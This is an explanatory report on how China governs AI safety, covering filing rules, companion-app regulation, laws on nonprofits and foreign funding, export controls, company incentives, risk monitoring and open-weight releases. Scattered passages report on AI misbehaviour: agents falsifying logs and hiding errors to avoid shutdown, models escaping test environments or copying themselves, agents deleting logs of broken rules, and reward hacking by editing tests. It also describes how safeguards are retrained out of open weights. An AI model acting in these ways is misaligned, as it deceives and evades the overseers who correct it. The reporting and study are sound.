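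Jeffrey Ding, who writes the ChinAI newsletter, told Sixth Tone in January 2024 that regulators could one day use the algorithm registry to govern human-level AI. He considered security work a building block for addressing the risks of more advanced systems. That October, Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI gave a more specific example in *AI Policy in China* (Ng, 2024). Ng explained that developers already have to assess themselves when they register, so regulators worried about biological weapons could ask them to include that risk.

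*Emergency response measures for catastrophic AI risk* (2025), a post by a co-author of a paper on Chinese AI regulation, argues that a state able to enforce rules on 31 content risks could also require companies to publish safety policies and test whether their models help people make biological weapons. The paper *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) likewise treats the existing assessments, monitoring and incident response as a foundation for rules on more severe threats.

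The CAC could easily adapt the filing, for example by adding an appendix in which a company reports how often its model tried to copy itself in 1,000 trials. Checking the report would be harder. An official with a test account can ask a chatbot about Taiwan and judge the answer, but to check for self-copying she would need to run the model as an agent on an isolated server. For biology, she would need experts who can tell a working protocol from a useless one. One lawyer told Bit Wise in 2024 that the CAC was already struggling to keep up with filings.

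Filing also comes late in a model's development. A model could escape from its test environment, as in the incidents that Wang Lihong of the CAC described, before the company applied to launch it. To cover this risk, regulators would have to extend the filing duty to training and internal use, which the Measures now leave out.

By spring 2026, regulators had not made the extension Ng described. The final list of 31 risks still left out TC260's early guidance on long-term risks, which had covered self-replication and misuse for cyberattacks and biological or chemical weapons. In March 2026, Corvino found that the CAC's rules and enforcement rarely emphasised misalignment or biological and chemical weapons, and that leading Chinese companies' poor results on tests for these risks had drawn little official response.

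In the spring of 2026, TC260 published a 90-page report that identified 11 threats from agents and proposed eight new standards. Most of the threats were practical, such as data leaks and unauthorised use of tools, but the measures also included limits on an agent's autonomy and ways for people to intervene. Concordia AI's list of the committee's six priorities for the year includes agent safety and technical guardrails but has no separate entry for biological risks.

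Regulators seem to prefer a light approach for ordinary uses. *Boiling the Frog* (2026), a paper that introduces a safety test for agents, describes China's emerging rules for lower-risk fields such as entertainment and office work as relying on self-assessment, reporting and industry self-regulation. The mandatory agent standard China has begun drafting could require more, so binding rules are likely to cover loss of control before they cover biological weapons.

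### What changed in the rules on AI companions

Regulators have already extended their tools to a new harm, emotional dependence on AI companions. The CAC and four other agencies issued final rules for companion services on 10 April 2026, effective 15 July. Services that pass certain thresholds, such as one million registered users, must undergo a CAC security assessment, and app stores must verify compliance before listing them, according to Chambers.

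Regulators relaxed some duties between the December 2025 draft and the final rules. The draft covered all "human-like" AI, while the final rules cover only services that provide continuous emotional interaction, with exemptions for tutoring and productivity tools. The draft also required a person to take over the conversation in an emergency, for example if a user talked about suicide. The final rules instead require the company to take "necessary intervention measures" and contact a guardian or emergency contact. As a result, a service with ten million users could need far fewer trained staff at night.

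Protections for children became stricter. The draft's single mode for minors became several modes for different ages. Companies now need parental consent for users under 14 and may not offer minors virtual partners or family members.

Concordia AI had expected regulators to drop requirements that companies would struggle to meet at scale. The comparison supports this, though it doesn't show who asked for each change. Bit Wise likewise describes the 2023 Measures as more lenient than their draft. But regulators kept and strengthened the duties that served a goal they cared about, including age checks and separate modes for minors, even though these are also costly.

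Even the softened rules led some major platforms to suspend their role-play features while they reviewed the requirements (Li, 2026, *Notes from the Asia-Pacific region*). Barbara Li, a lawyer at Reed Smith, still lists escalation to human agents in emergencies among the duties, so cautious companies may do more than Concordia's reading requires.

A proposed requirement to test whether AI systems resist shutdown would probably go through similar bargaining. Companies could argue that the tests are expensive and that no user has been harmed. The requirement would be more likely to stay in the rules if officials considered loss of control as pressing as harm to children. If they considered it a distant possibility, the final text might require only "necessary measures".

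### Which questions researchers can ask

Political limits still leave room for research on loss of control. The Cognitive Revolution cites Chinese papers on self-replication and on models that behave differently when they detect a test. Researchers at Beijing University of Posts and Telecommunications and China Mobile, a state-owned telecoms company, tested ten leading models as agents in dilemmas where they could complete the task only by acting maliciously. Eight misbehaved in more than 65% of cases. When the agents expected to be shut down, some falsified logs and hid errors to keep operating. Concordia AI featured the paper in its newsletter, so researchers with a state employer could evidently publish an alarming result.

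The limits are more likely to affect safety research with political content. In the sample questions that Alex Colville examined for the China Media Project, advocacy of human rights counts as a possible threat to state power, and some academic research counts as a possible form of "terrorism and extremism". The questions are used to test chatbots and do not govern what a university may publish, but a researcher who has read them knows which subjects officials consider dangerous.

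Content rules could affect honesty research, for example. To test whether a model conceals information, a team needs questions about facts the model has but has learned to withhold. Censored subjects, such as the events of 1989, would provide ready examples. A Chinese team can avoid them by training a model to hide an invented password and then trying to extract it. This takes more work, and the results may not carry over to models that learned to conceal information during ordinary commercial training.

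Other questions have no politically neutral substitute. Some foreign safety researchers regard government use of AI to manipulate information and shape public opinion as a catastrophic risk in itself. A scholar in Beijing could study how companies or criminals might use AI this way, but testing whether Chinese censorship systems do so would be dangerous. There is no public count of papers that researchers abandoned or universities blocked for political reasons, so the size of this loss is unknown. The loss is probably greatest in research on persuasion and the concentration of power, and much smaller in experiments like the Tsinghua team's.

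## Legal limits on organisations, foreign money and sharing findings

To found an ordinary nonprofit in China, people usually need approval from a "professional supervisory unit" (业务主管单位) before they can register with a civil affairs office. This unit is a state or party-backed body in their field that agrees to oversee the nonprofit.

Suppose five researchers leave the Tsinghua hub to start their own group. They want to spend two years studying whether training that stops a model from copying itself still works after developers retrain the model. A charitable foundation in California offers them 2 million yuan (about $280,000). The legal form they choose for the group determines whether they can accept the money.

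### The legal forms open to a small group

| Legal form | Whose approval the founders need | Other main condition | Where the foreign grant would stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Membership association | Supervisory unit and civil affairs office | At least 50 individual members or 30 member institutions | The group has only five people |
| Social service organisation | Supervisory unit and civil affairs office | Staff, premises and lawful assets | The group cannot find a sponsor |
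| Foundation | Supervisory unit and civil affairs office | At least 2 million yuan of its own at the start | The group has no endowment |
| Company or social enterprise | Ordinary business registration | None that matters here | Foreign nonprofits cannot easily fund a company |
| Unit inside a university | The university | A professor willing to host it | The grant can arrive, but the university controls it |

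The social service organisation is the nonprofit form that best suits a group of five people, but its main difficulty is finding a sponsor. A ministry or science association that agrees to supervise the group gains little if the research goes well, and may be held responsible if the group embarrasses a large developer.

Since 2016, national policy has allowed some groups to register without a sponsor if they do academic research and exchange in natural science or engineering. The five researchers could argue that experiments on self-copying qualify. If they also planned to advise legislators on AI, a registration officer could reasonably tell them to find a sponsor.

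An organisation can register as a company without a sponsor. Some such companies call themselves social enterprises, but national law has no separate legal form for these, so the label describes a company's purpose and gives it no way around the rules on nonprofits. A social enterprise of this kind can sell services, as Concordia AI has done, but it is badly placed to receive foreign charitable funding.

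### What a foreign funder must do

China's law on overseas nongovernmental organisations, in force since January 2017, governs the Californian offer. It covers foundations, think tanks and other nonprofits from outside the mainland, including charities in Hong Kong. The Ministry of Public Security drafted the law, and legislators passed it by 147 votes to one with one abstention, according to NPC Observer's *Law of the People's Republic of China on Managing the Activities*. The police also register foreign nonprofits and inspect their work.

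In the official English text, Article 9 requires the foundation to register a representative office or file documents for temporary activities. Until it does so, it may not work in the mainland or pay anyone else to work there on its behalf.

To open an office, the foundation must have been active abroad for more than two years, which excludes a new AI safety fund. It also needs a Chinese sponsor. The police have 60 days to decide on its application, but the law sets no deadline for the sponsor, so the foundation could wait indefinitely before it can apply. Once registered, it must each year send its sponsor a plan of projects and spending for approval.

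Temporary activities require less. The foundation needs a Chinese partner, which obtains the necessary approvals and files the agreement, the budget and the source of the money with the police 15 days before work begins. The money goes through the partner's bank account and is accounted for separately. Temporary activities can last at most a year, so the partner would have to file twice for the two-year study.

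A company cannot be that partner, because Article 16 allows only state organs, people's organisations, public institutions and social organisations. Opening a representative office might not solve the foreign nonprofit's problem, because Article 5 forbids foreign nonprofits to finance profit-making activities and includes no test for whether a company's free research counts. The company could still sell a safety evaluation to a foreign business, since the law covers only nonprofits, but the five researchers would then be working on the client's question instead of their own.

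The foundation also can't simply pay the researchers as individuals. *Overseas NGO Law FAQs* (2016) warned that funding or working with an individual in China could come under the law. If the foundation paid them without registering or filing, police could confiscate the money and, in serious cases, detain the people directly responsible for up to ten days. Researchers who knowingly accepted the money would face the same penalties. A fellowship in London is easier to fund because the law covers activities in the mainland. Such a fellowship fits the Tsinghua hub's plan to send students abroad, but it would move the group's research out of China.

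A university is a public institution and can therefore be the partner. Peking University's research office lists the *Law of the People's Republic of China on Administration of Activities* (2016) among its procedures for international scientific cooperation, so its administrators evidently expect the law to affect research. Under Article 53, exchanges between foreign and Chinese schools, academic organisations and science or engineering institutes follow other state regulations instead. A university in London clearly qualifies for this exception. Constellation in Berkeley might count as an academic organisation or as an ordinary nonprofit, and the article has no definition that would settle it.

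The five researchers would probably end up back at a university. They could do the study there, but the university would hold the account, employ the staff and decide whether to renew the project.

Chinese officials have long associated foreign-funded groups with political unrest, and the law forbids foreign nonprofits to finance "political activities" or threaten national security. In India, nonprofits need government registration or prior permission to accept foreign donations, must receive them through a designated bank and may not pass them on to other groups. China's law is stricter in that the foreign donor itself must register or have an eligible partner make a filing.

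### Data, secrets and software flaws

Once the group has results, other laws limit what it can send abroad, though the CAC's 2024 provisions on cross-border data flows are fairly permissive for researchers. Organisations may export data from academic cooperation without a security assessment if it contains no personal information or "important data", meaning data that could endanger national security, the economy or public safety if it leaked. They need not treat data as important unless the authorities have notified them or publicly announced that it is.

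China's data export rules would normally allow researchers to share logs of a model trying to copy itself. Data from a study of how chatbots answer suicidal users would be harder to share, because real conversations contain sensitive health information. Researchers could export records on fewer than 10,000 identifiable people under a standard contract or certification, but would need a CAC assessment for 10,000 or more. They could also anonymise the conversations, but would lose some detail.

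The rules on secrecy are much less clear. The revised Counter-Espionage Law of 2023 covers illegally obtaining or providing documents and data "related to national security and interests", even if they are not state secrets. The revised State Secrets Law of 2024 adds "work secrets", which are facts that state bodies learn in their work and that would do some harm if released. Neither law has an exemption for safety research. If a state laboratory tests a model for a ministry and finds that it can help design a weapon, the result could be a work secret or a state secret. The laboratory has another reason not to share the result with a foreign safety institute, because the institute belongs to a foreign government.

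Specific rules from 2021 cover software vulnerabilities. A product's maker must report a vulnerability to the industry ministry within two days of learning of it. Researchers generally may not publish a vulnerability before the maker has a fix, and they may not give unpublished details to anyone abroad except the maker. The state has an ordinary security reason to restrict publication, since criminals can use a published vulnerability before users install the fix.

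These rules have affected security research in at least one documented case. In late 2021 a researcher at Alibaba Cloud found a severe flaw in Log4j, a logging tool used across the internet, and reported it to the American foundation that maintains it. The industry ministry suspended its information-sharing partnership with Alibaba Cloud for six months because the company had not also told the ministry promptly. The duty to report within two days applies to makers, and Alibaba Cloud did not make Log4j, although its own products used it. Other companies could reasonably conclude that they should report more than the rule requires.

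It is unclear whether the rules cover faults in an AI model's behaviour. A bug that lets a stranger take over an agent is a vulnerability in the usual sense. A tendency to resist shutdown is harder to classify because it can cause harm without an outsider exploiting it and may have no simple patch. A cautious university lawyer might advise the group to tell the ministry first. If the group treats the tendency as a vulnerability, it also cannot ask a foreign team to check the result before publication.

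### Travel and the US Entity List

In early 2025 The Wall Street Journal reported that Chinese officials had told leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid visiting the United States unless necessary. The officials feared that travellers might reveal confidential information or that American authorities might detain them. Those who went had to report their plans and describe their meetings afterwards. This was guidance rather than a published ban. Separately, the State Secrets Law requires people with access to secrets to get approval before leaving the country.

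According to the same report, DeepSeek's founder had declined an invitation to the AI summit in Paris that February. He may have had other reasons. The Tsinghua hub's exchange plans suggest that officials treat students more leniently than the heads of leading companies.

The American government also imposes limits. In March 2025 the US Commerce Department put the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence on its Entity List, saying the academy was helping China's military modernisation. The academy rejected the accusation. Anyone sending the academy goods, software or technology covered by American export rules now needs a licence, which the department will normally refuse.

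The academy had co-hosted a meeting on catastrophic AI risks with Western scientists a year earlier. American researchers can still read its papers and publish their own, because published work falls outside those export rules. But they would need legal advice before sending the academy unpublished test software, and many universities would rather avoid the question. Graylin and colleagues found that export controls and such listings had replaced tariffs as the main Chinese complaint.

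### The export controls of 2026

China has begun building similar controls. In July 2026 Reuters reported that officials had met AI companies to discuss limits on exporting advanced models. According to RANE's *Beijing Explores Potential Export Restrictions on Advanced AI Models* (2026), officials also considered making leaks of AI technology an offence under the National Security Law and restricting funding for start-ups.

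On 16 October the Ministry of Commerce and the Ministry of Science and Technology published a draft list of 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI. The draft would ban the export of six of the AI technologies and require a licence for the other 17, according to the Beijing law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal (2026). The list was still a proposal in early December, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026). But exporters have had to register transfers of the listed technologies since the day of the announcement.

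Several items could cover safety work. Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026) sets out the technical conditions.

| Technology in the draft | Proposed rule | Safety work it could affect |
|---|---|---|
| AI that generates malicious code, evades defences and can attack critical infrastructure, defence or core government systems | Ban | Attack tools for testing what models can do |
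| Systems for verifying synthetic media in cross-border data, with at least 95% accuracy and recall | Ban | Some deepfake detectors |
| Other detectors of synthetic media with at least 98% accuracy and recall | Licence | More deepfake detectors |
| AI that finds software vulnerabilities above set benchmarks | Licence | Tools for finding flaws before attackers do |
| Weights and other core technology of very large or top-ranked models | Licence | Giving a foreign evaluator an unreleased model |

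The ban on attack tools is the rule most likely to apply to the five researchers' project. Alex Colville, now at the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, lists escaping test environments and self-replication among the abilities the ban covers (Colville, in *CAICT Warns of a Robotics Bubble*). A paper reporting how often ordinary models copy themselves should be allowed, but software that reliably gets a model past a network's defences might be banned if it were powerful enough to attack sensitive systems.

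Technology that is already public through a paper or an open-source release is exempt from the AI controls. Officials plan "automatic" licences for new open-source releases of restricted technology. The commerce ministry's spokesperson said that exporters could largely export as soon as they reported, according to etnet's *中國商務部：擬禁出口AI驅動惡意代碼生成與變異技術，確保AI處於人類控制之下* (2026). Colville notes that automatic licences for imported goods usually take ten working days. Officials plan nothing comparable for banned technology, and it is unclear whether a researcher could lawfully publish a banned tool for the first time, even though it would be exempt once public.

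Foreign testers could keep questioning Chinese models through an online interface, which the ministry does not count as exporting the model. This would let them measure how often a model attempts to copy itself, but they would need its weights to study its internal workings or retrain it. Sending an unreleased model's weights abroad would require a licence if the model had at least 2 trillion parameters, took at least 10^26 calculations to train or ranked among the global top ten on certain measures. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) reports that safety performance is one of these measures, so a developer could need a licence because its model was unusually safe.

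The ministry said it wanted to prevent misuse and "ensure that AI remains under human control", according to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026). That is a plausible reason for controlling attack software, but the list also covers chip designs and large computing clusters. The Indian Express' *China's AI export order is a switch, not a wall* took this as evidence that officials also wanted a competitive advantage. Global Times, a state newspaper, defended the revision in *The 'technology export barriers' label cannot be pinned on China* (2026), calling it routine and stressing that most AI technology could still be exported freely. China's leaders see no contradiction between security and competitive advantage. ChinaTalk quotes a 2020 speech in which Xi described protecting intellectual property as a matter of national security.

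China's draft would leave online access open, whereas the US Commerce Department had already blocked foreigners from using Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 in June 2026. The American order also covered foreign researchers at American laboratories, according to Mint's *AI in the grip of state control?*. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued, arguing that the department had exceeded its powers (Mayer Brown, 2026).

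### Telling a ban from caution

A researcher in China who does not share a tool abroad may be obeying a ban, or may not know whether a rule applies. Officials can resolve that uncertainty with a clear written answer, but lifting a ban requires a change in the law.

Within weeks of the October draft, Alibaba, Tencent and Moonshot released models with weaker offensive cyber abilities, Ding and Anderson report in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban*. They report that Alibaba also withheld the weights of its newest Qwen model. No export ban was in force, but the companies may have been preparing for one. They also had other reasons for the changes, since American rivals were restricting similar abilities and a security company had just reported that hackers had used DeepSeek's model against organisations in 14 countries.

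DeepSeek, by contrast, published DeepInfer, a system for running models more efficiently, four days after the announcement. It did so even though the system might have been restricted. Colville thinks it might qualify, partly because it supports a model that led a popular usage ranking, but nobody outside the ministries knows whether officials would rely on that ranking. Five researchers with no sponsor may not know whom to ask about a vague rule, whereas a large company can ask the ministry.

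Counting applications and refusals would help to separate the explanations. Suppose 50 Chinese teams have safety tools that foreign colleagues want. If 40 apply to share them and officials refuse 35, the law is the obstacle. If only three apply and officials approve all three, the other 47 may be afraid to ask or may have no interest in sharing, and interviews could show which. The commerce ministry is now collecting the transfer records, and its form also includes a question about exports made without a contract, which ChinaTalk thinks may be aimed at open-source releases.

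Changes in the rules can also help test whether legal uncertainty limits sharing. The 2024 data provisions clarified what counts as important data. If Chinese laboratories then shared more datasets with foreign partners while their sharing of software stayed the same, uncertainty had probably been limiting the sharing of datasets. A similar comparison would be possible if the ministry published examples of safety tools that need no licence.

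### Access and public criticism

Academics who advise Chinese officials can influence rules before they become public. They may see draft standards, meet regulators or persuade a state laboratory to let them test a model, but this access depends on trust. If the five researchers found that a state-backed laboratory's model resisted shutdown, they could tell its director privately and perhaps get the fault fixed. If they published first, they might reach more developers but lose access to the next model. A group with its own money and legal status could withstand that loss better than a unit that depends on its university.

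This arrangement allows alarming public warnings, as the careers of Andrew Yao and Zeng Yi show. Yao signed the 2023 appeal to reserve a third of AI research funding for safety, and the paper behind it discussed an irreversible loss of human control. Tsinghua later made him dean of its College of AI, and Xi Jinping praised his work in a 2024 letter. Zeng told the UN Security Council in July 2023 that AI posed a risk of human extinction, and he went on to lead Beijing's AI safety institute.

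Yao and Zeng spoke before such language was common among senior officials. Concordia AI noted that when a vice premier called AI a "gray rhino", an obvious but neglected danger, at Davos in 2025, the description was new. Later that year, an expert at a leading national security think tank also warned of losing control, according to AI Safety in China. So the two men were not just repeating an official line, though their warnings fit the government's support for international AI governance.

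Neither warning accused a Chinese ministry or company of negligence, which would be a harder test of official tolerance. Zhou Hui came closer when he criticised the enforcement of China's AI rules, but he was arguing for a national law that the cabinet had promised. Criticising the state's use of AI for surveillance or censorship would be far riskier.

These examples also come from successful careers. Yao had a Turing Award and Zeng an international reputation before they spoke, so officials had reasons to value them that don't apply to a new graduate. If a junior researcher drops a critical paper, or loses a post because of one, there may be no public record of it.

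## Competition and computing power inside AI companies

A safety engineer at a Chinese AI company can test its newest model without a grant, a sponsor or an export licence, but she needs processors and time that her managers could use to serve customers or train the next model. The leading start-ups lose money, release new models every few months and cannot freely buy the best chips, so her tests compete for resources with work the company needs to survive.

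### Revenue, release schedules and chips

Zhipu (Z.ai) and MiniMax listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange in January 2026, which made their finances public. In the first half of 2025, Zhipu lost 2.4 billion yuan, about 13 times its revenue of 191 million, according to Yicai Global's *Zhipu AI Soars in Hong Kong Stock Market Debut*. MiniMax's revenue grew from 24 million yuan in 2023 to 539 million in 2025, as China Daily's *MiniMax prepares for A-share launch* (2026) reported. It lost 12.76 billion yuan in 2025, mostly because of a change in the accounting value of its liabilities, and 1.92 billion without that change.

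Graylin and colleagues found that Chinese customers pay for video generation but very little for text and general assistants, so developers increasingly depend on sales abroad. Competition limits what they can charge. Moonshot AI, another start-up, charges $3 per million input tokens (words or parts of words) and $15 per million output tokens for its Kimi K3 model. The programmer Willison (2026) found seven providers offering K3 on one marketplace, most at the same price. If Moonshot raised its price to pay for safety tests, its customers could switch to another provider.

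Investors cover the losses. Zhipu planned to raise 15 billion yuan ($2.2 billion) through a second listing in Shanghai, and Caixin's *Zhipu Seeks $2.2 Billion Shanghai Listing to Fuel AI Expansion* (2026) linked such fundraising to the cost of computing power and model development. New models help attract this money. After Zhipu announced the full release of GLM-5.2 in June, its shares were nearly 820% above their listing price, according to the South China Morning Post's *Zhipu AI's stock rockets after Chinese firm makes GLM-5.2 open source*.

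Zhipu launched GLM-5 in February and GLM-5.3 in August. Hsiao reported in *Z.ai apology over GLM-5 rollout highlights operational risks for AI firms* that the company apologised publicly over billing and restricted access after the February launch.

American export controls have limited Chinese access to advanced AI chips since 2022, and engineers at the 2026 Shanghai conference described Huawei's alternatives as roughly two generations behind. Chinese developers still train their largest models mainly on Nvidia hardware they access through partners outside China. Adapting a model to Huawei's chips takes engineering time that a company could otherwise spend on products or safety.

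In July 2026, Moonshot stopped accepting new subscriptions three days after unveiling K3 because demand had overwhelmed its computing power, according to Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*. During such a shortage, running safety tests leaves fewer processors to serve paying customers.

A delay can cost far more than the test that causes it. MiniMax earned about 10 million yuan a week in 2025. If it held back a model for two weeks and lost half its sales in that time, it would lose 10 million yuan, while renting 100 processors for those two weeks would cost about 500,000 yuan at the price assumed earlier. The safety engineer could avoid some of the delay by testing unfinished versions, but she would have to repeat the important tests on the final one, because the last stages of training can change how a model behaves.

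### Safety as compliance

Graylin and colleagues conclude from conversations with unnamed people at the conference that Chinese laboratories generally treat safety as a matter of compliance. Readers cannot tell how many laboratories these people came from or whether they worked on safety.

A safety report that Alibaba published in April 2025 with a standards institute under the industry ministry supports the finding for one large company. According to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #20*, Alibaba trains its models on data suited to Chinese regulations, gives pre-approved answers to common questions, and screens other questions and answers for forbidden content. Before a release, its staff attack the model with two in-house tools, one of which generates attacks in several languages and over several rounds of conversation.

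Concordia AI found that most of this work served compliance with Chinese rules and that the report did not discuss catastrophic risks. Alibaba could have used the same attack tools with questions about pathogens, so the omission looks more like a choice of priorities than a lack of technical ability. The company may, however, have run such tests without publishing them.

### What the companies promised

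At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, AI developers from several countries signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. The three Chinese signatories are Zhipu, 01.AI and MiniMax. The commitments emphasize critical thresholds, levels of risk that a developer defines in advance and promises not to exceed without adequate safeguards.

The December 2024 domestic pledge, signed by 17 Chinese companies, puts less emphasis on thresholds. According to Concordia AI, the signatories promised to fund dedicated safety teams, test their models, protect data and infrastructure, allow outside oversight and advance research on frontier safety, particularly for agents and robots. CAICT asked them to report by 15 March 2025 on how they had organised their safety teams and what data they used for evaluations. It wanted to collect good practice and could not penalise companies that did not report.

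AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* (2025) notes that DeepSeek signed this pledge but not the version that CnAISDA issued in July 2025, and gives no reason. DeepSeek may have objected to the new text, or it may have paid little attention to a voluntary document.

AI Frontiers reported that none of the three Chinese signatories had fulfilled the Seoul commitments by October 2025, and called compliance elsewhere patchy. But the second update to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) found that at least 12 companies worldwide had written frameworks describing how they would test for severe risks and reduce them, more than twice as many as a year earlier.

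The three signatories' records have since diverged. In December 2025, the *AI Safety Index* (2025) from the Future of Life Institute, an American nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, noted that Zhipu's leaders spoke openly about existential risk. It found no credible monitoring or concrete plans behind such talk at Zhipu or the leading American laboratories. In August 2026, Zhipu delayed part of a release for safety reasons. That decision concerned one model, whereas under the Seoul commitments companies are supposed to set their limits in advance.

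MiniMax has disclosed more since its listing, though mostly about its business. There is little public evidence of what 01.AI has done on safety, even though its founder once proposed that AI companies assign a fifth of their researchers to it.

#### The listing documents

A prospectus can be better evidence than a pledge because a company's directors are legally responsible for false statements in it. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #25* described the Zhipu and MiniMax prospectuses as a welcome new view of the "safety narratives" inside major developers. But such narratives don't show how much a company spends on safety or how its models perform in tests, and a prospectus is meant to inform investors about risks to the business.

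The two companies' business plans help explain which harms each would notice first. ChinaTalk's *Zhipu and MiniMax IPO* counted 96 uses of the acronym for "model as a service" in Zhipu's prospectus. Zhipu sells access to its models, so its customers care whether an agent leaks their data or damages their systems. MiniMax also sells finished products, including a companion app, so it has to worry about children and emotional dependence, which the CAC now regulates.

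### What the Frontier AI Risk Monitor measures

Concordia AI's Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform tests models directly, so its results don't depend on what companies promise. It covers cyberattacks, biological and chemical risks, and loss of control. In each area, it combines a model's abilities and safety behaviour into a Risk Index, which is high for capable models with weak safeguards.

A simplified index shows how the two parts interact. It multiplies a capability score out of 100 by the share of safety tests the model fails. The index is not Concordia's own formula, and the scores are invented.

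| Model | Capability | Safety tests failed | Simplified index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last year's model | 20 | 40% | 8 |
| This year's model with the same safeguards | 60 | 40% | 24 |
| This year's model with better safeguards | 60 | 20% | 12 |

The index triples if the new model is three times as capable and its safeguards stay the same. Even if the developer halves the failures, the index is 50% higher than last year's.

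The platform's first report, *10 key insights from the Frontier AI Risk Monitoring*, provides a baseline from late 2025. It found that over the previous year the highest risk index had risen by 31% for cyberattacks, 38% for biological risks, 17% for chemical risks and 50% for loss of control. The highest index is the worst score any model has reached so far, so it can never fall, and one careless release could raise it even if most models improved. Risk indices for OpenAI's GPT and Anthropic's Claude models stayed low, while those for the DeepSeek, MiniMax and Alibaba families rose early and later fell in at least some areas.

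In May 2026, Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* reported that safeguards against misuse had improved while safety against loss of control had stagnated. In August it reported that risk indices had risen severalfold and that multiple models had crossed a key threshold. Both findings can be true because capability can grow faster than safeguards improve, as in the table.

The size of the increase in the August figures is less certain than its direction. Concordia AI had launched version 2.0 of the platform on 19 July. If it changed the tests or the scoring and did not rescore older models in the same way, some of the rise could come from the new method. The severalfold increase is also far larger than any rise in the first report. A real increase is still plausible, because models became much better at cyberattacks in 2026.

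#### Why misuse and loss of control diverged

The most likely reason is that developers already know how to train a model to refuse. An evaluator can test a safeguard against misuse by asking for help with a toxin and checking the answer. A developer can collect thousands of such requests and reward the model for declining them. Refusing also helps models pass the compulsory content tests, so developers can use the same staff and methods for dangerous questions as for forbidden ones.

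Loss of control is harder to train against, because the user may ask for nothing harmful. An agent told to finish a software project might delete a log that shows it broke a rule, and its developer cannot list every such case in advance. Training can also make this behavior more likely if it rewards a model for completing a task and does not check how the model did it. Customers will not complain about a deleted log they never see, and no Chinese rule yet requires companies to measure this behavior before a launch.

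This explanation fits the incentives, but Concordia's scores alone can't confirm it. Tests for loss of control are also less mature, so scores could be stagnant partly because the tests miss real improvements. Researchers could test the explanation by checking whether scores improve at companies that start rewarding agents for honest logs.

### The bargain of open weights

Many Chinese developers publish the weights of their best models, partly because they lack chips. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told Scientific American that a company without enough hardware to serve every user can let other companies host its model. The model spreads while the developer still sells its own subscriptions and access to the model.

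However, hosts can take customers from the developer. Moonshot's licence for K3 deals with this by requiring model-hosting businesses whose revenue, including that of affiliates, exceeds $20 million over twelve months to sign a separate agreement. The Strategist's *Some Chinese AI will go closed-source, but not all* reports that, according to technicians at Moonshot, the research team favoured openness while the marketing team wanted the higher revenue of a closed model. Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek* describes the long-term viability of these business strategies as uncertain.

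Open weights are a great help to outside researchers. The Tsinghua team can download a model, examine its internal workings, retrain it and repeat a test without asking the company, and another laboratory can check the result on an identical copy. Open weights also help cyber defenders. Kristy Loke, writing with Graylin and colleagues, recounts that the AI platform Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to defend itself against a cyberattack after a proprietary American model had refused to help.

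The same access also lets users remove safeguards. A hosted chatbot has usually been trained to refuse certain requests, and separate software screens what users ask and what the model answers. Someone who downloads the weights can run the model without the screening software and retrain it on examples of complying with harmful requests. Retraining takes far less computing power than building a model. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reports an evaluation of GLM-5.2 that placed it a few months behind leading American models in capability but far behind them in safety.

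For a similar reason, a company cannot withdraw a model after publishing its weights. If Moonshot found that a hosted model could help design a weapon, it could switch the model off for every user that day. If it had already published the weights, it could delete its own copy and warn its customers, but other people's copies would keep working. Its licence might deter a cloud company with a legal department but would do little to stop a criminal group.

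In 2026, British and American government agencies tested the cyber abilities of K3, a model whose weights Moonshot has published. On a test of writing attacks against known software flaws, K3 scored 32%, compared with 24% for GLM-5.2, which NIST, the American standards agency, had considered the most cyber-capable open-weight model as of June. K3 was still well short of the best models. In 41 tasks based on the software engine inside the Chrome browser, it never managed to run code of its choice, while the strongest comparison models did so in 20 on average. The agencies also found that K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting such attacks, according to TechInformed's *Open-weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*.

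Chinese officials allowed the open release of K3, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4, and Tech Policy Press' *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* infers that they did not consider these releases an unacceptable risk. They benefit from openness because it puts Chinese technology into workflows around the world. The Jamestown Foundation's *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* expects that they may introduce graded rules, which could leave most models open and restrict the most dangerous. Such rules would have to apply before a model is published to have much effect.

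### Signs of change in 2026

When Zhipu launched GLM-5.3 in August, it held back the weights for two weeks to test and strengthen its controls. It had trained the model specifically for cybersecurity work. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking as U.S. AI* (2026) reports the company's claim that its models found more than 2,400 security flaws, including over 1,000 rated critical or high. Some were in the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs much of the internet.

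A staged release gives defenders time to fix such flaws before attackers can run the model privately. A two-week delay is a real sacrifice for a company that had released its previous model only about two months earlier, but it gives hospitals and small firms little time to install updates. The delay also had commercial value because it advertised the model's power. Zhipu was claiming at the time that GLM-5.3 had beaten Anthropic's Mythos 5 on a cybersecurity benchmark, according to Semafor's *New Chinese model adds to AI competition* (2026). The company did release the weights of a related model, GLM-5.3 Flash, under a permissive licence, as *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reported.

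Moonshot reduced the offensive cyber abilities of its Kimi models that autumn, after the government tests of K3 and within weeks of China's draft export controls. Whatever the motive, limiting a new model's abilities does not change the copies of K3 already in circulation.

ByteDance's new safety department may matter longer than either decision, because its staff will still be there when the next model is ready. The company also keeps some of its models closed, so the department could change or withdraw them after launch. The strongest sign of its influence would be if it delayed a release against the product managers' wishes.

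In October 2026, Concordia AI covered DeepSeek's methods against reward hacking, in which an agent earns credit for a task without doing it as intended, for example by editing a test so that faulty code passes. DeepSeek has a commercial reason to prevent this because customers dislike it, but the research is also relevant to loss of control. Companies may make faster progress on problems like this one than on dangers that don't yet affect a product.

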